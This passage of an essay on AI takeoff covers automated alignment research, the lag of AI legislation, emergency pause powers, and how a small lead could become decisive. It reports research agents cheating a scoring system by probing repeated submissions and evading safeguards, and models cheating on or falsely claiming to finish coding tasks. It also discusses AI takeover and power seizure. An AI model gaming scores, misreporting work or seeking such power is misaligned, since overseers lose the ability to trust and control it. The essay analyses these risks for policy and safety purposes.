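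Wen and colleagues measured how much of the gap in accuracy between a small model and a larger one each method recovers. If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger one would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels, a method that gets the larger model to 65% recovers a quarter of the gap, or 0.25. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and got no higher than 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

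The comparison makes the agents look slightly better than they were, because the people tuned old methods while the agents were free to invent new ones and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. The agents used these repeated submissions to cheat, for example by changing the answer to one question and seeing whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. None of the researchers had predicted the kinds of cheating they found, and the agents got around their attempts to prevent it.

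A better test is how well the agents' ideas worked elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the idea badly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgments.

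The agents also saved little calendar time. They took five days and the people took seven, though the agents got much further. Wen and colleagues think that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but that would work only for experiments that can run at the same time.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a broader set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model. The agents had up to 48 hours, and each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip. They couldn't copy a stronger model's answers or use the test questions.

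Three to five tests measured each failure, and a method that left any of them unimproved scored zero overall. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test. The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures, and the best ones also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also had an AI auditor make up scenarios and talk to the models for one, three or five turns. The trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation.

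Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years of experience, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of these problems. On all seven failures they chose, the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But each researcher had only one try and couldn't improve an idea after seeing its result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Because the scores were noisy, some of the advantage from taking the best attempt was luck.

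*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version of the study on Anthropic's blog, reports that the fixes made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the study's check for lost abilities because it used too few questions to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

Another experiment comes close to the handover that the bootstrapping plan requires. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

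That is impressive for 60 hours' work, though the early version had already had some alignment training, and the 65% comes from the kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on. The two models were also only 2 points apart on the Epoch index (156 and 158), which is about the gap that a two-month test leaves at the current pace. Nobody has shown that the same approach works across the 20-point gap that the test would leave at ten times that pace.

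### When a good answer is hard to recognize

Both experiments relied on scores that people had good reason to trust. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote of the April experiment in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that suggesting research directions was the only meaningful part left to people. By August even that seemed less necessary. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, though people still picked the failures and the tests.

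Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of alignment research offers no such score. Checking whether a program runs is easy, but judging what an experiment on a weak model shows about a stronger one is much harder, and even experts may get it wrong in consistent ways. Training an AI to satisfy those experts then teaches it to produce work that they find convincing, including whatever mistakes they tend to miss.

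An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which the model being tested can see. Current systems already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

Combining many results can also give false confidence if the studies share a flaw. Suppose ten studies test an AI for scheming, and each has a 50% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, a scheming AI has about a one in a thousand chance of passing all ten. If there is a 10% chance that they all share a false assumption that makes them useless, the AI's chance of passing rises to about one in ten, even though nobody made a mistake in any individual study. Copies of one AI could produce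 far more than ten studies, but they are especially likely to share assumptions.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train AI for such work. One is to train it on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. The other is to break a hard judgment into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. Neither has yet solved the problem. Someone still has to know whether the skill carried over, and the easier judgments may share assumptions, as the ten studies do.

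Alignment researchers also have less room to learn safely by trial and error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the AI Security Institute, says the important question is whether AI can automate alignment research as fast as it automates research that makes AI more capable. A developer who wants a better coding model can train one, try it and learn from the result. A researcher who wanted to learn the same way whether a powerful AI would seize control would have to give it the chance to do so.

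Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more hopeful. He thinks much alignment research is like normal science, which people have a good record of judging. Conceptual work is harder to judge because people can do little except think about it. But AI that automated the experimental work could do an enormous amount of testing, which would help people automate the conceptual work too.

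Wen and colleagues make a similar argument about the problem they studied, how a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor. If somebody found a general way to do this, people could use it on questions they can't grade reliably. That would be a big step, but their agents received a score calculated from the correct answers, even though they weren't supposed to see those answers. With a superhuman AI, nobody would have the correct answers needed to calculate a score.

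The evidence supports Carlsmith on failures that show up in a test. Researchers can already automate much of the work on those failures, and a faster AI would probably do it faster. But the evidence doesn't yet show that AI can judge whether the next generation of AI is safe to use, and bootstrapping depends on that judgment.

Time is a problem even for failures that people can measure. Chen and colleagues' five agents each made about 30 attempts per failure, learning from one attempt to the next. If each attempt needed a five-day test, those 30 rounds would take five months instead of two days. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only in work that lasts for days. They worry that alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capability, not that it would stop improving.

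People would also struggle to keep up with the results. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all the runs and wrote a short paper on each. Reading them at one an hour would take a person 40 working weeks. So far, Wen and colleagues find it much quicker to understand and check their agents' ideas than to come up with them, and a trusted score removes the need to read most of the papers. Without such a score, human review could limit how fast the research goes. If review took up a quarter of safety research and AI made the rest 100 times faster, safety research overall would go only about four times as fast.

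### What a long stall would contribute

AI progress isn't stalling as of late 2026. If it did stall later, safety researchers would gain years to work, with a lot of help from automated researchers. In Chen and colleagues' study, an automated researcher cost roughly $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for its experiments, while human researchers earned $150 an hour. Even if AI never got any better at research, ten years of this automated work could deal with many of the failures that people know how to measure.

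The value of those years depends on how much of the work still applies to the AI that ends the stall. *Short timelines* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable for safety than time before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems. One commenter on the essay guesses that it is ten times as valuable. On that guess, four months of takeoff are worth about three years of ordinary research, and a ten-year stall is worth about three times as much as those four months. If only a third of the earlier work applied, the whole stall would be worth about as much as four extra months of takeoff.

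Much of the existing safety work on language models would probably still apply if the stall ended because those models gained some missing ability. But if that ability was learning on the job, test results would be less useful than before, because an AI could keep changing after it passed a test. Testers would have to keep checking it while people used it.

A new paradigm, such as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, would be a bigger problem. Some methods in Chen and colleagues' study edit a pattern inside a language model that makes it refuse requests, and an AI built on other principles might have no such pattern. Even among language models, one method can still work on a model 4.7 times larger while another doesn't help on a commercial model.

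Researchers have already been through one paradigm change. *Short timelines* quotes Jan Leike, one of the researchers on the April experiment, who recalls that a few years earlier the most likely path to human-level AI seemed to be agents that learned from scratch by playing games. Such agents would have known little about what people value, whereas language models learned a great deal about it from human writing, which in Leike's view made alignment a lot easier. A new paradigm that relied less on human writing could remove some of that advantage, though older research on agents that learn for themselves might then become useful.

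General methods are more likely to still work after a sharp takeoff. Researchers could still keep test questions where an AI can't reach them, have a second system read the AI's code, and make the AI describe an experiment before it sees the result. People who had spent years catching AI systems cheating would also know roughly what to look for.

A stall would therefore help most with research whose steps have to happen in order, because people could finish many of the early steps before the work became urgent. It would help much less with tests that take a long time to run and with learning from failures. If the AI that ended the stall was really new, neither could begin until someone had built it.

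## What governments could do in time

Making a law, like doing safety research, takes steps that have to happen in order. Someone drafts a bill, legislators debate it, an agency writes the detailed rules, and companies get time to comply. In Chan and colleagues' example, a government that started work when the pace of AI progress had doubled would have roughly seven months before the pace reached ten times its original level.

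### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties due later. Some of the heaviest duties cover "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone these, and the change took effect eight months later, in July 2026, days before the first deadline. The duties for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the act was proposed. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

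ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the EU proposed its AI Act, and negotiators had to add separate duties for general-purpose models. These duties matter more for a takeoff than the rules on AI in hiring do, and the EU didn't postpone them. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

American states have been quicker. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about a year after it was introduced. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and the final version became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18 months after the legislature's vote. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and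 requires independent audits from 2028.

New York is keeping to its schedule. The state opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law, as reported in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

Congress could still override the states. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors has since published an outline under which stronger state laws would survive, but the full text isn't out yet. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take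 Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) quotes a Utah legislator who objects to a clause that would override state laws for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) find it unclear what Democrats will do about AI and think states may move faster.

Governments can act much faster than usual when they are frightened. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over COVID-19. But everybody could see that emergency, and the money went out largely through existing tax offices and banks. If AI research sped up inside a company, outsiders might see no sign of it, and few officials would have the powers or the training to respond.

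### Which laws reach AI used inside a company

An intelligence explosion would probably start with systems that only their developer uses, so a law that applies when a company releases a model could miss it.

| Law | Start | Reach over AI used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | December 2027 and August 2028 | Covers listed uses such as hiring; AI research isn't one of them |
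| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Unclear, because purely internal processes are exempt |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, summaries of internal risks, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, but with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Broadly similar requirements, plus audits of whether the company complies |

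The exemption for internal processes comes from the EU act's preamble. It applies when a developer uses its own model for work that isn't essential to providing a product to others and doesn't affect people's rights. Whether it covers an AI that designs the developer's next commercial model could be argued either way.

New York's law is clearer. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. It must also state in any incident report whether the incident involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the public report on a model is due only when the company deploys it. A company could therefore use a new model for its own research for a year without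 having to publish a report on it, although the state would receive four risk summaries in that time.

Those summaries are about risk, and a company could write one without mentioning how fast its research is moving. Chan and colleagues complain that current reporting rules either don't cover internal AI research well enough or don't specify which figures to report. Quarterly summaries would also be too infrequent. At ten times the current pace, two and a half years' worth of progress would happen between summaries. The 72-hour deadline doesn't help, because a sudden acceleration presumably isn't an incident if nothing has gone wrong yet.

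The fines are small too, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The toughest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and for the smallest of these, a $3 million fine is about 0.6% of revenue.

These rules might not apply to a late takeoff at all. New York's law and the federal bill cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a brain-like AI. Even a card that did a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26. A first version a thousand times less efficient might still stay below the threshold. Legislators chose that threshold with language models in mind, and might not have thought to change it after a long stall.

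### Acting early or waiting

Even a government that could pass a law in a month would have to decide when to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about the risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

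Early rules don't always last, though. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. The new version relies on notices, and the privacy group EPIC said it removes "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Colorado's change and the EU's delay, both made while AI was advancing quickly, suggest that legislatures can undo an early mistake more easily than the dilemma implies. But a useful rule could also disappear before anyone needs it.

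A long period of disappointing AI progress would make governments even more tempted to wait. People see the paperwork and late products that a rule causes every year, but not the disasters it prevents. Politicians would also be reluctant to burden an industry that was already losing investors.

Years without a takeoff are some evidence that the danger is smaller than people feared. Suppose a government thinks the chance of a takeoff starting is equally likely to be 10% a year or 1% a year. After ten years without one, it should think the 10% figure is only 28% likely to be right. The chance of a takeoff starting within the next three years, which is about how long a new law might take, falls from 15% to just under 10%. These numbers are made up, but they show how a government could have good reason to worry less and still need to keep preparing.

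In one scenario from *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, AI progress plateaus in 2026 and policymakers stop believing that AI will give anyone a decisive military edge. One company gambles on a last enormous training run, which works, but policymakers dismiss it as an isolated success. Within months a rival publishes a similar model, somebody removes its safeguards, and automated hacking spreads. Governments then hastily ban the open publication of large models, but nobody can take back the copies already online.

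This is fiction, and the plateau it predicted by 2026 hasn't happened. But the order of events is believable, because officials who have heard several false promises about AI would be hard to convince that the next one was real.

### What later AI could solve

Perhaps governments needn't prepare for much besides alignment. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, their other preparations won't matter, and if it is aligned, it can help them with other problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this argument for some problems. For example, if AI will soon be much better than people at finding drugs, having people search for them now only helps until that AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later.

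But some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, perhaps well before anyone had built a superintelligence. Asking a later superintelligence to restore the old constitution wouldn't help, because the group would control that system too.

Other solutions take years, however clever the adviser is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives as examples negotiating treaties, setting up institutions and teaching officials enough to judge the advice they get. Political terms also last for years, so if a takeoff lasts six months, whoever is in office when it starts will probably still be there when it ends. Voters would have to choose suitable people beforehand.

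Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share the resulting wealth and power. Suppose the United States and China both think they might lose. Each could prefer a guaranteed 20% of that wealth and power to a 20% chance of all of it, because a fifth of something so enormous would already give it most of what it wanted.

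This argument depends on the winner keeping its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible would be very hard. A stall might be a good time to try, since it would be especially hard to guess who would eventually win. But leaders who didn't expect AI to advance much further would have little reason to spend years negotiating about it.

Officials also can't benefit from AI advice if they aren't allowed to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. A government could finish the routine work of changing procurement rules and training staff during a stall, and these changes would be useful even if no takeoff came.

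### Cyber defence and vaccines

How much AI can help with defence depends on how much of the defence is digital. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to speed up together in computer security, where both are largely digital. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can help an attacker exploit it or help the owner repair it.

Requiring a manager to approve every repair, for instance, can still slow the defenders down. Breaking Defense reports that the US Army, which ran a war game with technology executives about a crisis set in 2027, is now considering when to let defensive AI agents act with less human involvement. One of its advisers suggested that the army might accept more risk during a wartime cyberattack than in peacetime. A government can decide in advance how much risk to accept, though an agent with more freedom could also do more damage by mistake.

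Biological defence has more steps that AI can't hurry, such as making a vaccine and giving it to people. Procedure can add to the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. This may have been partly because they must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

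Governments can shorten some of these steps before a crisis by changing the notice rules or paying for spare factory capacity. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on an exercise by the research organisation RAND, proposes better biological surveillance, early-warning systems and ready-made playbooks. Most of these measures would also help against natural epidemics, so they would be easier to defend in a budget during a long stall in AI progress.

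### Powers that wait for evidence

Chan and colleagues propose doing the slow preparation now and using it only if the evidence calls for it. Governments could first require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their algorithms are improving. Companies would also report how they divide research spending among people, chips for experiments, and chips for running AIs that do research. Economists need that breakdown to better estimate the returns to research effort.

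*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers around the world agree on, also supports reporting by leading developers. Chan and colleagues would consider going further by placing outside inspectors in some companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants.

The next step would be to make it possible to pause specific AI research jobs. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, data centre operators and AI companies work out how to do this in advance. Hospitals and shops could then keep using a company's existing models while its automated researchers were switched off. Governments could also limit how much AI abilities increase in a given period, which would give testers a chance to finish.

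A selective pause would be hard to enforce. A company can use the same chips, and even the same model, to answer customers and to do AI research, so an operator might not be able to tell the two apart without the company's help. A company that wanted to continue could disguise its research as customer traffic. Governments would need ways to check for this, which Chan and colleagues want them to develop before any agreement depends on them. Some companies have paused risky training voluntarily, but a government couldn't count on that in a race.

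Someone also has to decide when to use these powers. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as AI doing 50% of the work of machine learning researchers. Without an agreed trigger, each advance in AI might look too small to act on.

This trigger would be hard to apply. By Anthropic's own figures, it would already have gone off if it measured AI's share of the company's code, but not if it measured the share of research and development that AI completes largely on its own. AI could also do half the work without speeding up research much. A useful trigger would probably need to combine AI's share of the work with a measure of how fast the company is progressing.

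### Rehearsing the response

Chan and colleagues also want governments to write emergency plans and test them in war games. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told American legislators that the government should have plans ready for losing control of an AI or a surprise Chinese lead. Such a plan would have to settle who may order a pause, what evidence they need, and whom they call at each company and data centre.

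RAND has run several games of this kind. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one. Participants played the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security, and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. The most relevant lesson was that response plans have to exist before the crisis begins.

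*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a second game, in which the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that being first would bring a large advantage were inclined to cut the normal process short. RAND and its partners have since held exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

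A few games can reveal that nobody knows who is in charge, but not which policy would work. They also leave out a big part of the problem, because the organisers tell the players that there is a crisis. In a late takeoff, officials might first have to recognize the crisis from months of ambiguous reports. A more realistic game would include some rounds in which nothing was wrong.

Rehearsal might also improve decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if it had unfolded ten times faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that he and his colleagues would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if they'd had to decide within 24 hours.

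### What preparation can cost

Emergency powers can be abused. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows down every AI company except one it favours. Such a government could use a pause to concentrate power while claiming to protect the public. Requiring the legislature to renew each order after a month would reduce this risk, but a takeoff might be nearly over by the first renewal.

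Pauses also delay benefits. An intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and some people would die waiting for them. But the delay is no longer than the pause. If the explosion would bring a cure forward by ten years, a three-month pause gives up one fortieth of that gain. The loss would be much larger if a temporary pause became permanent.

False alarms would be common if takeoffs are rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a takeoff starting in any given year, and the agreed trigger detects 90% of takeoffs but also goes off in 5% of years without one. Only about a quarter of alarms would then be real. Over ten years without a takeoff, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, which might lead people to ignore the next alarm.

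The first response should therefore cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, such as daily reports instead of quarterly ones and a visit from inspectors. The government could order a pause only in cases the inspectors confirmed. But the company's AI could keep improving while the inspectors worked.

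## How a small lead could become a decisive one

During a takeoff, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does now. Ord warns that when AI improves AI, the leading system pulls further ahead of a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A government that inspects or pauses one developer has to consider that the others will keep working.

### Three months on an accelerating curve

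Chan and colleagues' example of a takeoff can be extended to two developers. The leader's software takes 4.5 months to double in quality for the first time, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The follower's software goes through the same doublings three months later.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's software | Follower's software | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
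| 3 | 1.6 times | 1 (just starting) | 1.6 times |
| 10.5 | 8 times | 3.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 14 | 32 times | 9.4 times | 3.4 times |
| 16 | 128 times | 20 times | 6.3 times |
| 17 | 512 times | 37 times | 14 times |

The follower stays three months behind the leader all the way to 512. But software doubles almost four times in the last three months, compared with less than once in the first three. If it had kept doubling every 4.5 months, the leader's advantage would have stayed at 1.6 times.

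The calculation assumes that both developers have the same number of chips, that AI does all the research at both, and that neither learns from the other. It also leaves out limits on data and experiments. If the follower had half as many chips, it could run only half as many automated researchers. With Chan and colleagues' value for the return to research labour, it would then progress 38% as fast as the leader would with the same software. But if the follower stole a month-old copy of the leader's software, the leader's advantage at month 17 would fall from 14 times to about 3.3 times.

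Software that is 14 times better lets its owner train a model of a given ability with a fourteenth of the computing power, but it doesn't make the owner 14 times as powerful. At about 4.5 points per doubling of efficiency, the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index would grow from about 3 points to about 17, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Nobody knows how much such a gap would matter in a war or a negotiation. It could matter a great deal if it included the ability to break into any military network, but very little if it consisted mostly of better mathematics.

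### The argument for a decisive lead

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known argument that one project could come to dominate the world. He calls a lead a *decisive strategic advantage* if it gives its holder enough technological and other advantages to dominate the world completely. Katja Grace summarizes his reasoning in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). In some historical cases, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. If a takeoff is shorter than that, the leader finishes its takeoff before any other project starts one. If it is somewhat longer, the second project may already be accelerating when the first reaches superintelligence, but it could still be far behind, like the follower in the table.

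Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI with a decisive lead would be more likely to use it than a group of people would. A government would probably decline a gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, but an AI might accept it.

Nuclear weapons show how hard it is to tell whether a lead is decisive. For four years only the United States had them, and it didn't take over the world. One commenter on Grace's post thinks it could have, by attacking Soviet cities at once and quickly building more bombs. Another replies that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, much of its army, and most of its factories to Germany, so losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled it.

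Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive lead. He imagined a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. A country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could plausibly have conquered the world during or after the Industrial Revolution, though probably not for much of earlier history. If the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up, 30 years becomes four months to three years, and leads that long are fairly common.

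Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has secret ideas that its rivals would need three months to discover. If everyone starts working ten times as fast, the rivals will need only nine days. To stay three months ahead, the company has to keep ten times as many ideas secret.

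A company that makes all its own discoveries does this automatically, because its research speeds up along with its AI. But if 90% of its new ideas come from published work, its rivals get those ideas too, and its lead in time shrinks sharply. The table therefore describes a leader that no longer needs the rest of the field, which is more plausible for a company with millions of automated researchers than for any company today. Kokotajlo still thinks a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive lead, but he gives no calculation for this figure.

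### From better AI to power

The most peaceful way to turn better AI into power is to get rich. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* points out that if AI can do most work, economic power will depend on how much AI you can run, much as it now depends on labour. But in a guest contribution to Grace's post, Christiano calculates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to make up for its small size and outcompete the rest of the world.

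AI companies have grown a lot since he wrote that in 2014. Chan and colleagues note that the leading ones are investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Christiano reckons that a company spending $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain. It would still have to sell its AI to earn money, which would give customers, and possibly rivals, much of the benefit. A government could also seize the company, and Christiano thinks an economically dominant firm would be more likely to lose its assets by force than to take over everyone else's.

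Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. A cyberattack doesn't require customers or factories, and the attacker needs to find only one serious flaw that the defender's AI missed. But a defender whose AI is a few months behind may already have fixed most of the flaws, and some important systems aren't connected to any network. Even a very successful attack might not disarm a country with nuclear weapons, and shutting down its power grid while leaving it a few working missiles could be a terrible mistake.

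New weapons could overcome that problem if the leader could make them quickly enough. Cotra says in the Planned Obsolescence essay that a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it meant a lead of centuries in weapons technology. Physical technology would have to advance 400 times as fast as it used to for six months to equal 200 years of progress. At ten times the old pace, six months would equal only five years, and a country whose weapons are five years behind can usually still defend itself.

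The time needed for laboratory work and manufacturing is the main reason to expect the lower figure. Chan and colleagues say that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and someone has to set up supply chains for special materials. A country could have an excellent design for a missile shield and still need years to build it. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, is less cautious. It compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. But the coalition had already built its aircraft and trained its pilots, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

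A company could also gain power from inside a state. Kokotajlo imagines one using AI to take over its own government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, without having to fight an army. Chan and colleagues mention that people with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key officials. Later, if AI did the work of soldiers and civil servants, fewer people would have to cooperate with a coup.

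Commenters on Grace's post compare this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men. Sceptics reply that the Spaniards had many local allies and carried diseases to which the locals had no immunity. Kokotajlo answers that an AI would have allies too, since it could advise one side in a human war and end up in charge afterwards. But the Aztecs had no warning about what Spaniards might do, whereas many people are already suspicious of AI companies. Governments could watch a large project closely, and its staff could report what it was doing.

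A developer gets none of this power if its AI doesn't do what the developer wants. Scott Alexander says in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that if AI went from slightly above human level to godlike powers overnight, nobody would have a chance to fix its faults along the way. The AI might gain a decisive advantage, but the company that built it would be as helpless as everyone else.

### How leads leak away

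Alexander mainly argues that few technologies have a winner. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but that didn't let his descendants dominate the world, and every developed country now has electric power. Cars and computers spread similarly. He thinks AI will usually be like the stealth bomber, where the country in second place has a slightly worse aeroplane. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't.

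He makes an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which a country six months behind could find overnight that its rival has fusion power and starships. He was sceptical of such scenarios when he wrote the essay, but Alexander (2025), in *My takeaways from AI 2027*, takes seriously the possibility that software alone could drive the change within about a year. The first nation to reach superintelligence would then gain a decisive advantage, and open models would be too far behind to act as a check. So whether AI is a race depends largely on how fast the takeoff is.

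The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more power from spreading a general-purpose technology throughout its economy than from inventing it first. Spreading it takes decades and many trained engineers. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, for example, but the United States became the leading economy, in part because it spread new ways of making machinery across its industries.

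Ding's argument is strongest for factories, armies and the wider economy. It is weaker for AI research, because a company can use a better model in its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. AI might also spread through an economy faster than electricity did if it can do the work of engineers who are in short supply. But even if a company's AI became superhuman at software, most of the roads, power stations and weapons in its country would still be decades old.

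Even if AI became far more capable than all of humanity, no single group would necessarily control it. Grace points out that copies of the same AI could work for thousands of different owners, just as new technologies have usually had many owners. In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo describes the standard objection to his own view, which is that there would be many close rivals who would trade with each other, steal each other's secrets and join forces against whoever got too far ahead.

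In theory, followers could quickly overtake the leader by joining forces. Suppose three followers, each with as many chips as the leader, pool everything when they are three months behind. Together they can run three times as many automated researchers as one of them could alone. In Chan and colleagues' model, they would overtake the leader in less than a month. If tripling the researchers only tripled the pace, they would need about six weeks. In practice, agreeing on who is in charge might take them longer than that.

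### The leads of 2026

The data on current leads mostly support the view that leads fade. GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI reports that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. In some of those changes, a company's new model probably replaced its own older one, since Epoch AI's list of record-setting models has OpenAI's o3-pro directly after o3.

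Open models, which anyone can download and run, aren't far behind either. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a gap of three months and 7 points.

Open models may be more than four months behind. Eight points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from companies running open models badly for their customers. The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a test on assembling IKEA furniture in which open models are about seven months behind.

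Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, though the gap has been as short as four months and as long as 14. If a takeoff began with a seven-month gap and both countries followed the curve in the table, the American advantage in software would grow from about 3 times to about 70 times. With a four-month gap, it would grow from 1.8 times to about 23 times.

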